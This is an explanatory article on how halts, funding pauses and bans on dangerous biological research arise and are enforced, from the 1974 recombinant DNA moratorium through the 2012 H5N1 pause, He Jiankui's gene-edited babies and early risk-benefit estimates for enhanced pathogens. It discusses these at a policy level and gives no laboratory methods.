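# How bans and pauses on dangerous biological research are decided and enforced

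## What counts as dangerous biological research, and who can stop it

Restrictions on dangerous biological research are agreements, funding rules and laws that stop or limit experiments that could start a severe epidemic. The first modern one came in 1974, when American microbiologists agreed to suspend work on recombinant DNA (genetic material joined together from different organisms) until they had met to discuss its safety. Debate has since shifted to viruses, especially experiments that make a virus more dangerous in order to study it. All of these restrictions are meant to reduce catastrophic biological risk, which is the chance that a biological agent, released by accident or on purpose, causes harm on the scale of a severe pandemic or worse.

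### Basic terms

Biosafety covers the practices, equipment and buildings that protect people from accidental exposure to a biological agent and keep the agent from escaping. Biosecurity deals with theft, misuse and deliberate release, and it covers dangerous knowledge as well as samples. The United States Government (2026) makes the same distinction in its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, describes how US government scientists reported in 2014 that they had shipped live anthrax bacteria in place of inactivated ones. That was a biosafety failure, whereas theft of the same bacteria by an employee would have been a biosecurity failure. The two need different remedies because laboratory containment can't prevent the misuse of a dangerous result once it is published.

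Laboratories grade their containment from biosafety level 1 to 4. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) describes the US version. At level 1, staff work on open benches with agents not known to make healthy adults ill. Level 2 is for agents of moderate hazard; access is restricted, and staff use a safety cabinet for any step that might create an infectious spray. Level 3 is for agents that can cause serious or lethal disease when inhaled, and it requires special engineering. Level 4 is for frequently fatal agents that have no vaccine or treatment. The institution and the lead scientist choose the level together. The federal manual that describes the levels is advisory, although some agencies make following it a condition of a grant. Biosafety levels cover how to handle an agent but not whether to make it.

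Dual-use research has a legitimate purpose but could also serve a harmful one. Much of biology fits this definition, so policy focuses on dual-use research of concern (DURC), whose results someone could readily misuse to cause serious harm.

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger property. Most of it is uncontroversial. At a workshop summarised in the National Academies' *Potential Risks and Benefits of Gain-of-Function Research* (2015), the virologist Kanta Subbarao gave the example of making vaccine strains grow in higher yields, a routine step in vaccine work. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed publications on gain and loss of function together and found that about 24% related to vaccine development. Many workshop participants objected to the term because it covers such routine work, and they feared that a policy aimed at a few experiments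 would spread to much of virology. The disputed research makes pathogens more transmissible, more virulent or harder to treat. It causes most concern when it could produce a potential pandemic pathogen, meaning one likely to spread widely among people and cause serious disease.

### The ferret experiments of 2011

The standard example of disputed research involves H5N1, a bird flu virus. It seldom infects people, but the World Health Organization (WHO) stated in December 2011 that about 60% of those infected had died. The National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints that statement. H5N1 had not caused a pandemic because it did not spread easily from person to person, and virologists did not know whether it ever could.

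Two groups studied whether the virus could gain that ability in mammals, one led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, paid for the work. Both groups used ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in studies of how influenza spreads, and each produced an H5 virus that spread between ferrets through the air.

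Kawaoka defended the research in a comment in *Nature* in January 2012, which the University of Wisconsin–Madison summarises in its release *Nature: Kawaoka authors commentary on flu research*. He argued that influenza viruses mutate constantly and that some of the changes the two teams had identified were already present in wild H5N1 in certain countries. Health authorities who knew what to look for could monitor those viruses and target them with eradication efforts and countermeasures. He added that his own virus had killed none of the ferrets and that existing vaccines and antiviral drugs worked against it.

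The alarm was mainly about Fouchier's virus, and he had helped to raise it. Several accounts, including *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, quote him calling the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the US government on research open to misuse, feared that a hostile person or state would copy the work. Other critics feared that the virus would escape from a laboratory.

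Part of the alarm rested on mistaken press reports that most or all of the exposed ferrets had died. CIDRAP News' *With new data, NSABB may revisit H5N1 studies* (2012) reported Fouchier's explanation in February 2012 that ferrets that caught the virus through the air fell ill but survived, and that it spread less efficiently than the 2009 pandemic influenza. He did not know whether it would spread among people if it escaped. Michael Osterholm, a member of the NSABB, was not reassured. In West Hawaii Today's report of the correction, he argued that a virus 20 times less virulent than wild H5N1 would still cause a pandemic worse than that of 1918. A twentieth of wild H5N1's 60% death rate is 3%, compared with about 2% in 1918. But the 60% figure would be too high if doctors had missed many mild infections, and ferrets cannot show how lethal such a virus would be in people.

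The NSABB first advised the journals to leave out key details and then, in March 2012, recommended publishing revised versions of both papers. Epstein points out that the board had no legal authority over the articles, and that the United States had no general policy for research that creates or enhances potential pandemic pathogens.

### Who can stop research

Several kinds of people and bodies can stop an experiment, each within limits.

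- Scientists can stop their own work and ask colleagues to join them. Such an agreement needs no law and crosses borders easily, but anyone who declines to sign may carry on.
- Universities and companies control their own buildings and staff, and they can halt a project whoever pays for it. Their review committees know the work at first hand. They also judge colleagues whose grants support the institution.
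- Funders can refuse to pay, including for work abroad. They can attach conditions that reach beyond the grant itself: the Congressional Research Service notes that NIH's rules on recombinant DNA can apply to a whole institution, even to experiments that NIH does not fund. A laboratory that takes no public money generally stays outside federal policy.
- Journals can reject a paper or ask for cuts. They act late, when the organism already exists and several people know how to make it.
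- Suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA can check an order and the customer, and refuse the sale. They need not ask who funds the project, but they see only the work that involves an order.
- Legislatures can bind everyone in a country, private companies included. A US law of 2002 requires registration of any person or organisation that holds one of the listed "select agents"; the list had 68 agents and toxins in August 2024. The register for 2022 held 234 organisations and 8,516 people. No other federal law on laboratory biosafety and biosecurity carried comparable penalties in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service.
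- Treaty bodies work through states. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids states to develop or stockpile biological weapons, permits research for peaceful purposes, and has no inspectorate.

WHO has a different sort of influence, because laboratories obtain influenza samples through its network, as both ferret teams did. Countries with outbreaks supply the samples, so their goodwill matters to every influenza laboratory. Under terms that WHO's member states adopted in 2011, a laboratory that receives a potentially pandemic influenza virus must collaborate with scientists in the country of origin and credit them. WHO's statement, reprinted by the National Academies in 2013, warned that the H5N1 research must not undermine this arrangement.

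### Moratorium, pause, ban and prohibition

A voluntary moratorium is a legally non-binding agreement among researchers to pause certain work. In January 2012, for example, 39 influenza researchers promised to pause theirs for 60 days, then extended the pause to about a year.

A funding pause is a funder's temporary refusal to pay for a class of research. In October 2014 the US government stopped paying for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the air. The pause was to last until a new policy was ready, and an agency head could exempt work urgently necessary for public health or national security. Axios' *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research* (2025) reported that President Trump ordered another halt in May 2025, again until a new policy existed. NIH suspended funding for 40 experiments that July.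 According to Reason (2025), some critics of the research had wanted an immediate funding ban instead.

A funding ban has no end date. The US policy of July 2026 bars federal money for dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research, which is defined by seven listed outcomes and a test of serious harm to society. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) announced the policy to grant applicants.

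A legal prohibition makes the work itself unlawful, whoever pays for it. The United States has no such prohibition on DGOF research as a class, and the government acknowledges in a footnote to the 2026 policy that stopping all such research would take a statute. For a laboratory funded entirely with private money, a moratorium is only a request, and a federal funding ban does not apply.

### The unilateralist's curse

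Gaps in coverage matter even if every scientist is careful and well-meaning. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Suppose several people can each take a step that affects everyone, and each will take it only if they think it would do more good than harm. Everyone's estimate contains some error. If the step is in fact harmful, most will see that and hold back, but the outcome depends on the person with the most optimistic estimate, who can act alone. The more people who can act, the more likely it is that one of them has made a large enough mistake to go ahead.

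If each of *N* laboratories has an independent probability *p* of misjudging a harmful project as worthwhile, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If ten laboratories each have a 10% chance of making this mistake, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 65%. With twenty laboratories it is 88%. To bring the risk for ten laboratories down to 10%, each would have to cut its error rate to about 1%.

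This calculation depends heavily on the assumption that laboratories make their mistakes independently. In practice they read the same papers and attend the same meetings, so their mistakes may overlap. If all ten always made the same mistakes, the risk would stay at 10%. The risk in a real field lies somewhere between 10% and the figure for fully independent laboratories. The H5N1 case illustrates that there is seldom only one actor. Two groups on different continents had comparable results ready at the same time, so the finding would still have come out if only one of them had held back.

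Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone. They can pool their evidence, or accept a group decision, such as a majority vote, while still disagreeing with it. They can also demand a wider margin of benefit before acting, because being the only one in favour is itself a sign of error. In the example above, the chance that a majority of the laboratories (six or more of the ten) err is about one in 7,000 if their errors are independent. Bostrom and colleagues cite the 1974 moratorium as a case of scientists deferring to a joint decision.

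The same arithmetic is a reason to limit how many people can veto a project. If five reviewers can each block a valuable project, and each independently misjudges it as harmful 10% of the time, the project is blocked about 41% of the time.

Bostrom and colleagues also raise a historical objection to their own argument. Dissenters acting alone brought about much of what people now regard as progress, and a rule of conformity might have stopped them. A forum reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, rejects the general conclusion because of that record. The original paper answers that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that earlier societies may have been so deferential that some extra boldness did good. Neither answer proves that conformity would have helped overall. But the case for conformity is stronger for research that could start a pandemic than for science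 at large, because nobody can take back a virus once it is spreading.

### Main episodes, 1974 to 2026

Most entries are American because the United States has changed its rules often and in public. The latest is a draft policy for all biohazards that would replace NIH's recombinant DNA guidelines. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) opened the draft for comment until October.

| Date | Episode | Kind of measure |
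|---|---|---|
| 1974 | American microbiologists suspend recombinant DNA research until the Asilomar conference of February 1975 | Voluntary moratorium |
| 1975 | The Biological Weapons Convention enters into force | Treaty |
| 1976 | NIH issues safety guidelines for recombinant DNA research | Grant condition |
| 2002 | Congress requires registration of those who hold listed dangerous agents | Law |
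| 2003 | A group of journals agrees to screen papers for content open to misuse | Publication control |
| December 2011 | NSABB advises withholding details of the two H5N1 papers | Advice on publication |
| January 2012 | Influenza researchers halt H5N1 transmission experiments for what becomes a year | Voluntary moratorium |
| March 2012 | The US government adopts its first general policy on DURC | Project review |
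| February 2013 | The US health department sets criteria for funding certain H5N1 experiments | Project review |
| October 2014 | The US government stops paying for certain work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | Funding pause |
| December 2017 | The US health department adopts a review framework for enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, and NIH lifts the pause | Project review |
| May 2024 | The White House issues a combined policy on DURC and enhanced pandemic pathogens | Project review |
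| December 2024 | Scientists warn in *Science* against making mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of life's usual molecules | Call for restraint |
| May 2025 | President Trump orders a halt to federal funding of dangerous gain-of-function research until a new policy exists | Funding pause |
| July 2026 | The US government bars federal money for DGOF research | Funding ban |
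| August 2026 | NIH proposes a biosafety policy covering all biohazards | Draft grant condition |

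## Voluntary halts called by scientists

A voluntary moratorium can begin within weeks, but its organisers have to specify which experiments should stop, persuade competitors to join, and decide when work may resume. American biologists developed a way to do this in 1974, and influenza researchers partly copied it in 2012. In 2015 an international committee on human gene editing took a looser approach, which a researcher in China ignored.

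### The Berg letter of 1974

By 1973 biologists could make recombinant DNA and copy it inside bacteria. Scientists at a conference that year asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the Academy gave the job to a committee under Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University. Berg had already given up a plan of his own to put tumour virus DNA into bacteria. Time's *Doomsday* recounts that he was "really shocked" when other scientists began requesting materials for the same type of experiment.

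The committee met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in April 1974 and published its appeal in *Science* on 26 July. The eleven signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had helped to invent the technique and had as much to lose from a halt as anyone. In the appeal, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to join them in deferring two types of experiment:

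- Type 1 would give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that their strain did not already have. It also included new combinations of resistance to medically useful antibiotics, unless the combination already existed in nature.
- Type 2 would join DNA from cancer-causing viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria or viruses.

The committee worried about these experiments because researchers copied the DNA in *E. coli*, a bacterium whose relatives live in the human gut and swap genes with other bacteria. New genetic material might spread in ways nobody could predict. The signatories asked only that colleagues carefully weigh any plans for a third kind of experiment, which put other animal DNA into bacteria.

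"Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules," the 1974 letter that called for the halt, gave two different conditions for ending it. Near the start, the deferral was to last until scientists had "better evaluated" the hazards or could prevent the molecules from spreading. The last paragraph required only "attempts" to evaluate the hazards and "some resolution" of the open questions. The looser wording might have caused trouble if the halt had gone on for long, but the signatories also asked for an international meeting early in 1975, so everyone knew roughly when a decision would come. They asked the director of NIH to set up a committee to study the hazards and write guidelines. They conceded that the risk was potential rather than demonstrated, and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen.

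Many scientists protested the moratorium, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes it as "universally observed" and as the first in the history of science. Nobody inspected laboratories, so the phrase can only mean that no breach came to light. A secret breach would have been difficult, though, because few groups had mastered the technique and newcomers had to ask them for materials.

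### Asilomar and the matching of containment to risk

In February 1975, about 150 scientists from several countries met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide whether the pause should end. Lawyers and journalists also attended. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) reported their conclusion that most of the work should go ahead under safeguards, but a few experiments should wait.

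The participants disagreed about how dangerous particular experiments were, and they had few data to settle it. They did agree that the strength of containment should match the estimated risk, and that precautions should start out strict and change as knowledge improved. The summary statement set four grades of containment, for minimal, low, moderate and high risk. Staff at the lowest grade followed the ordinary practice of a hospital microbiology laboratory, while those at the highest worked behind air locks and showered on the way out.

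The scheme combined physical barriers with biological ones. Researchers would use bacteria and carrier DNA too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The organisers expected such strains to make the work safer "by many orders of magnitude". Participants agreed to share improved strains freely and insisted that researchers test the weakened strains before relying on them.

The conference reopened much of what the Berg letter had closed, and it added some prohibitions that the letter had lacked.

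| Experiment | July 1974 | February 1975 |
|---|---|---|
| Adding antibiotic resistance | Defer if new to the strain | Allow for established human pathogens at moderate or high containment |
| Copying toxin genes | Defer if new to the strain | Defer |
| Joining animal virus DNA to bacterial carriers | Defer | Allow at moderate containment, generally with weakened bacteria |
| Putting other animal DNA into bacteria | Weigh carefully | Allow at low or moderate containment, depending on the animal |
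| Copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens | No separate rule | Defer |
| Growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that make harmful products | No separate rule | Defer |

The scheme was still voluntary. The organisers urged individual scientists to follow it until national bodies had written their own codes. They acknowledged that researchers knew little about how long laboratory bacteria survive in the outside world, and that the molecular biologists building the new molecules seldom studied such questions.

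### The NIH Guidelines and the Cambridge halt

NIH made the Asilomar scheme a condition of its grants in June 1976. The 1974 pause had been voluntary, but scientists who broke the new rules could lose their funding. The NIH Guidelines graded physical containment from P1 to P4 and banned several kinds of experiment, including the deliberate release of recombinant organisms into the environment. The advisory committee requested by Berg's group, later known as the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, drafted the Guidelines. Each institution also had to form a biohazards committee, the forerunner of today's institutional biosafety committee, to check that its facilities and training were adequate.

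The new rules did not satisfy Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, who wanted a ban. Harvard University planned to build a special laboratory for the work, and a local weekly ran an exposé. The city council held its first public hearing on 23 June 1976, the day NIH issued the Guidelines. According to the transcript in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), Vellucci told Harvard's delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet" because most people in the room were laypeople.

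At a second hearing on 7 July, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reports that it covered only experiments needing P3 or P4 containment, although The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* later described it as a halt to all recombinant DNA research. The council extended it by four months in total. The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends DNA Experiment Ban* quoted George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, calling the first extension "very important but largely symbolic". Wald also raised a problem that general rules on containment don't reveal, which was that the building chosen for the new laboratory was 50 years old and full of ants that he believed nobody could get rid of.

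The council had also asked for a review board. In a letter, the city manager explained that he had considered filling it with supporters, opponents and some neutral citizens, but rejected the idea (City of Cambridge, 1976). He instead chose residents with no experience of biological research. According to Cambridge Day, they included a nun who worked as a nurse, a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company, a scholar of urban development and a physician. They met twice a week for four months and heard both sides as a jury would.

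The board agreed unanimously that the research should go ahead under the NIH Guidelines with some local additions. Dalton recounts in *DNA, Eventually* that Vellucci tried to extend the halt by another 90 days and got 30. In February 1977 the Cambridge City Council passed the board's rules as an ordinance. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* reports that the vote was unanimous and that even Vellucci supported it. Among other things, the ordinance required any institution proposing such research to prepare a manual of its procedures. Unlike the Guidelines, it also bound companies with no federal grant.

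The Cambridge episode is evidence that the public can be involved without losing the research. It is weaker evidence that the citizens reached an independent view, because the scientists in favour had the more polished argument, according to Cambridge Day.

### Why NIH loosened the rules

NIH relaxed the Guidelines in 1978 and several times afterwards, based on three kinds of evidence. By the early 1980s, most recombinant DNA experiments were exempt or needed only the lowest containment.

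Specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 and concluded that K-12, the weakened strain of *E. coli* used in laboratories, was very unlikely to become an epidemic pathogen. NIH scientists also tested one of the feared outcomes directly and found that bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus were far less able to infect mice than the virus itself. Basic research gave further reassurance when biologists discovered, also in 1977, that stretches of other DNA interrupt most animal genes. Bacteria cannot remove these stretches, so they can seldom make a working animal protein from unprocessed animal DNA.

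The loosening does not prove that the original halt was an overreaction. Nobody had this evidence in 1974, and the halt held up a short list of experiments for less than a year. The strict rules that followed are easier to criticize, because they delayed a much wider range of work while the reassuring results came in. Those results concern weak laboratory bacteria, so they do not show that work on a virus that already kills people is safe.

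### What Asilomar left out

The summary statement covers hazards to laboratory workers, the public, animals and plants. It does not mention the use of recombinant DNA in weapons or the ethics of altering human genes. Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law at Harvard, and her colleagues have argued that the scientists at Asilomar took for themselves the right to define the problem, and that by defining it as laboratory safety they made it a problem only they were qualified to solve. Other people, such as the residents of Cambridge the following year, then had to react to a question the scientists had already framed.

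Berg replied in later years that gene therapy and most kinds of misuse were far in the future in 1975, while experiments were waiting and their safety was urgent. A narrow agenda also made agreement possible, because the participants had only a few days and could barely agree about containment. This is a fair answer on ethics, since postponing the debate about human genes did no obvious harm. It is less convincing on weapons, because the Soviet Union was then building up a secret programme that would apply genetic engineering to them. Asilomar could hardly have stopped that programme, as scientists working on secret orders would not have kept a voluntary promise, but the participants could have warned governments that the technique had military uses.

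NIH and the government partly addressed the complaint about the public's role, but only three years later. From 1978, NIH required institutional committees to include members with no other tie to the institution, and the government added more non-scientists to the national advisory committee.

In February 2025 about 300 people gathered at Asilomar to mark the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 conference. The organisers put biological weapons and artificial intelligence on the programme and invited ethicists, historians and security specialists along with biologists, in effect accepting that the 1975 agenda had been too narrow. It is unclear whether a meeting that broad could agree on a halt. The 2025 meeting covered several fields and, unlike the one in 1975, did not have to decide whether to end or extend a pause.

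### The influenza pause of 2012

On 20 January 2012, after two months of alarm over the ferret experiments, 39 influenza researchers published a joint letter in *Science* and *Nature*. They agreed to a 60-day halt on research likely to make highly pathogenic H5N1 viruses more transmissible in mammals, and on experiments with the live viruses already shown to spread between ferrets. They made no commitment about whether the two disputed papers would be published.

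CIDRAP News' *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012) cites a report that the idea for the pause came from Paul Keim, chair of the NSABB, and from Fouchier and Kawaoka, who had led the two ferret studies. The influenza researcher Adolfo García-Sastre also helped start the letter announcing it. Fouchier said "It's a pity that it has come to this" and admitted that the researchers were worried the government would move to stop the research.

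Berg's group wanted to find out how dangerous the work was in 1974, whereas the 2012 signatories wanted time to explain their research's benefits and safety measures and to let governments consider what to do. In a comment in *Nature* published within days of the pledge, Kawaoka called it "irresponsible" not to continue the research, according to a KFF summary of press coverage.

NIH (2012) immediately announced that it, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and other US agencies would "also abide by this moratorium", both in their own laboratories and as funders. In Scientific American's *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012), Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH institute that had paid for the ferret studies, said that researchers had not wanted an open-ended commitment and that 60 days was reasonable "as a start". In the same article, Michael Osterholm,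 an NSABB member, welcomed the pause but doubted that anyone could write a workable international policy in two months.

Osterholm was right about the timing. At a WHO consultation in Geneva in mid-February, participants recommended continuing the pause until the relevant authorities had settled the safety and security conditions for further work. The researchers agreed. From then on the pause had no end date, and lifting it depended on governments that had not committed to deciding quickly.

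By July the signatories were divided. At a meeting in New York, Fauci urged them to continue the pause until there had been an open public process, and he warned that influenza scientists could "no longer be the only players" in deciding whether to do the experiments. Robert Webster, a senior influenza researcher, agreed. Fouchier wanted to end the pause, pointing out that some participants used no US money and worked in countries that planned no new rules. CIDRAP News' *Fauci urges continuing pause on risky H5N1 studies* (2012) reports both positions.

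In October, the three scientists who had initiated the pause, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012), argued in *The Pause on Avian H5N1 Influenza Virus Transmission Research Should Be Ended* that some countries had now met the conditions and that it was unreasonable to wait for the rest. They cited a Dutch advisory commission, which had found the existing containment at Fouchier's laboratory still appropriate. Canada's health agency had chosen a different level of containment, requiring biosafety level 4 for H5N1 viruses able to spread efficiently between people. The United States had not finished its review, so scientists there were still waiting.

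The pause ended on 23 January 2013, a year and three days after it began. In *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*, Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues (2013) declared that the aims of the pause "have been met in some countries and are close to being met in others". They told other scientists not to restart work in any country that had yet to decide, which ruled out the United States and all US-funded work abroad.

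By that date, both disputed papers had appeared in full, WHO had issued safety recommendations, several governments had reviewed their rules, and the United States had its first general policy on dual use research of concern (DURC). Epstein describes how NIH had also taken comments on draft funding criteria for H5N1 work at an international workshop in December.

However, no independent body had compared the risks of the research with its benefits. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, therefore called the decision "premature and irresponsible". He complained that the year's meetings had relied on handpicked panels that prominently included scientists and funders with a stake in the work. *Nature*'s editors also regretted the missing analysis, though they credited the pause with closer scrutiny of the claimed benefits and better explanations of the precautions. Osterholm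 trusted Fouchier and Kawaoka to do the work safely but feared that published details would reach less careful laboratories or terrorists. CIDRAP News' *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013) reports all three reactions.

Kawaoka answered that the benefits outweighed the risks, and the 40 signatories of the final letter argued that a dangerous H5N1 virus might emerge in nature anyway. That is a reason to do the research at some point, but it does not address Ebright's objection that the people who wanted to resume the experiments had also judged whether the conditions for resuming were met.

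### Heritable genome editing

The third case raised concerns about medical ethics and patient safety rather than a pandemic. It is useful here because scientists agreed on a clear rule, assigned no one to enforce it, and saw a colleague break it.

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so that the resulting child can pass the change on. In December 2015 the US national academies, the Royal Society and the Chinese Academy of Sciences held a summit on gene editing in Washington. The organising committee concluded, in the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), that laboratory research on embryos could proceed but that an edited embryo should not be used to start a pregnancy. It called any clinical use "irresponsible" until researchers had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and there was "broad societal consensus" about the proposed use.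 The committee spoke only for itself, asked no laboratory or clinic to sign anything, and acknowledged that regulation was up to each country. A UNESCO committee recommended a moratorium the same year, according to *Ethical considerations of gene editing and genetic selection*.

In November 2018 He Jiankui, an associate professor in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited to resist HIV. *Making sense of it all* reports that he made the announcement on YouTube on 25 November. At the second summit, in Hong Kong, he said that another woman was pregnant.

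A Chinese court convicted He Jiankui and two colleagues in December 2019. It sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, then about $430,000. Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019) reports prosecutors' evidence that his team had fabricated an ethics review certificate and recruited eight couples in which the man had HIV. A third gene-edited child had been born by the time of the verdict.

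The three were charged with illegal medical practice because none of them was qualified to work as a doctor. China later amended its civil and criminal codes to prohibit implanting edited embryos (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025, *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*). In Scientific American's *What CRISPR-Baby Prison Sentences Mean for Research*, Wei Wensheng, a gene-editing researcher in Beijing, called the sentences "definitely a deterrent" to similar misconduct in China. They may well be, but a court imposed them after the babies were born.

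In the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018), the Hong Kong summit's organisers condemned the experiment and said that clinical use was still irresponsible, but they proposed to define a "rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards clinical trials. Some scientists wanted a firmer stop first. In March 2019 Lander, Baylis and colleagues called for a temporary worldwide halt in *Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing*. The group included Wei and Paul Berg, whose own letter had appeared 45 years earlier. According to The Hastings Center's *Moratorium on Human Genome Editing*, the halt would cover the creation of gene-edited children but not laboratory research or treatments that change only a patient's own non-reproductive cells. The Hastings Center also notes that Jennifer Doudna, a pioneer of the editing technique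 CRISPR, criticised the proposal.

No binding worldwide moratorium followed. Much of the restriction on heritable editing comes from national rules instead. Zou and colleagues cite a 2020 survey of 96 countries in which 70 had clear policies against heritable editing and none allowed it. Denis Rebrikov, a Russian scientist they also mention, proposed editing embryos to prevent inherited deafness but had not done so because the Russian authorities had not approved it. The only prior check on He Jiankui's work was an ethics review, and his team forged the certificate.

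### Why two halts held and one failed

| | Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | H5N1, 2012–13 | Heritable editing, from 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable laboratories | Few, with more preparing to start | Few, in a limited number of countries | Many |
| Scope | Two listed types of experiment | One virus and one property, plus existing strains | Any clinical use |
| Funder backing | NIH helped to pay for Asilomar and then wrote rules | US agencies joined the pause | None in the 2015 statement |
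| Exit condition | Some evaluation of the hazards, with a meeting due in early 1975 | 60 days, later replaced by official decisions on safety | Safety resolved and broad societal consensus |
| Outcome | No known breach | No known breach | Three children born |

A clear scope did not ensure compliance. The call to start no pregnancy with an edited embryo was easier to understand than either type of experiment in the Berg letter, and He Jiankui could not have misread it, but he went ahead anyway. A clear scope helps people who already mean to comply and lets others recognise a breach, but it can also leave gaps. The 2012 pledge named only H5N1, and within months of its end Chinese authorities were reporting deaths from another bird flu, H7N9, which raised the same questions.

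The number of laboratories able to do the work mattered more. The 39 scientists who signed the 2012 pause included the leaders of both disputed projects, and most people able to do such work knew one another. Embryo editing required a cheap, widely taught technique and the ordinary skills of a fertility clinic. He Jiankui needed no rare virus or high-containment building, and the organisers of the 2015 summit could not have listed everyone able to do what he did.

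The end of the H5N1 pause offers a rough test of how much funders' backing matters to a voluntary halt. In January 2013 Fouchier said that within weeks he would restart the part of his work that NIH did not fund. Kawaoka, who depended on US approval, had to wait. Collins and Fauci (2013), in *Statement of Drs. Collins and Fauci concerning intention to lift moratorium*, confirmed that US-funded researchers at home and abroad had agreed to hold off until the government finished its funding rules, which it did in February. Fouchier and Kawaoka had signed the same letter, but their paths differed afterwards because of who funded their work. The comparison involves only two laboratories, in countries with different rules, but it fits Fouchier's remark in July 2012 about colleagues who had no US grants.

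Exit conditions involve a trade-off. A short, fixed term makes it easier to recruit people who oppose a longer halt, as Fauci's account of the 60 days suggests, but it can run out before anyone has learned anything. A condition such as "broad societal consensus" won't expire too early, but no one can say when it has been met or who should decide. Berg's group came closest to a solution by tying a loose condition to a meeting within months. The organisers of the H5N1 pause could have improved on this by naming an independent panel to compare risks and benefits before work resumed, a step that Ebright and the editors of *Nature* found missing a year later.

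## Estimating the danger and weighing it against the benefit

In the three years after the influenza pause ended in 2013, epidemiologists, virologists and a government contractor tried to compare the risks of experiments on enhanced viruses with their benefits. Their estimates of the danger differ by a factor of tens of millions, mostly because the researchers disagree about a few inputs for which there is hardly any data.

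### The expected-deaths formula

Risk analysts multiply the probability of a harm by its size. For accidents in a laboratory that works on potential pandemic pathogens, the calculation is:

expected deaths per laboratory-year = chance of a laboratory infection × chance that it spreads widely × deaths if it does

A laboratory-year is one laboratory working for one year. "Expected" means an average over a great many such years. In nearly all of them nobody would die, and in a very few a pandemic would kill millions.

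Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, and Thomas Inglesby, a specialist in health security, applied this formula to influenza viruses that researchers make transmissible. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, used these inputs:

- Infection: US laboratories registered to hold select agents reported four infections at biosafety level 3 over 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% a year.
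- Spread: simple models put the chance that one infected worker starts an uncontrolled outbreak at 5% to 60%. A more detailed simulation gave 10% to 20%.
- Deaths: past influenza pandemics infected 24% to 38% of the world's population, which was then about 7 billion. The virus might kill 1% of those infected, or up to 60% if it stayed as lethal as wild H5N1 appeared to be.

The first two inputs give each laboratory a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic each year. Adding the third, Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year. They put the smallest pandemic at 2 million deaths, which appears to be a mistake. A 1% fatality rate among 24% of 7 billion people gives about 17 million deaths, and only a figure of that size produces their lower estimate of 2,000. Without rounding, the inputs give about 1,700 to 1.9 million expected deaths. The fatality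 rate accounts for a factor of 60 in that range, and the chance of spread for a factor of 12.

Lipsitch and Inglesby used a second set of accident data, from the laboratories of the NIH institute for infectious diseases. Staff there had three accidental infections in 634,500 hours of work at level 3, or about one for every 100 years of full-time work. At that rate, the estimate of expected deaths ranged from 10,000 to more than 10 million per worker-year.

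They called the calculation illustrative and said it might be too high, because most of this work takes place in laboratories with more than standard level 3 precautions and because a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people. It might also be too low, because the 2,044 laboratory-years included laboratories at other safety levels and because some countries have weaker standards than the United States.

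### Fouchier's estimate and the reply

In January 2015, Ron Fouchier, whose ferret experiments had started the controversy, replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* that a national average ignored the precautions at his own laboratory in Rotterdam. His staff had long training, handled the virus only inside airtight cabinets, and did animal work in pairs. The laboratory vaccinated them against the strain they studied, gave them antiviral drugs after any possible exposure, and had a quarantine policy.

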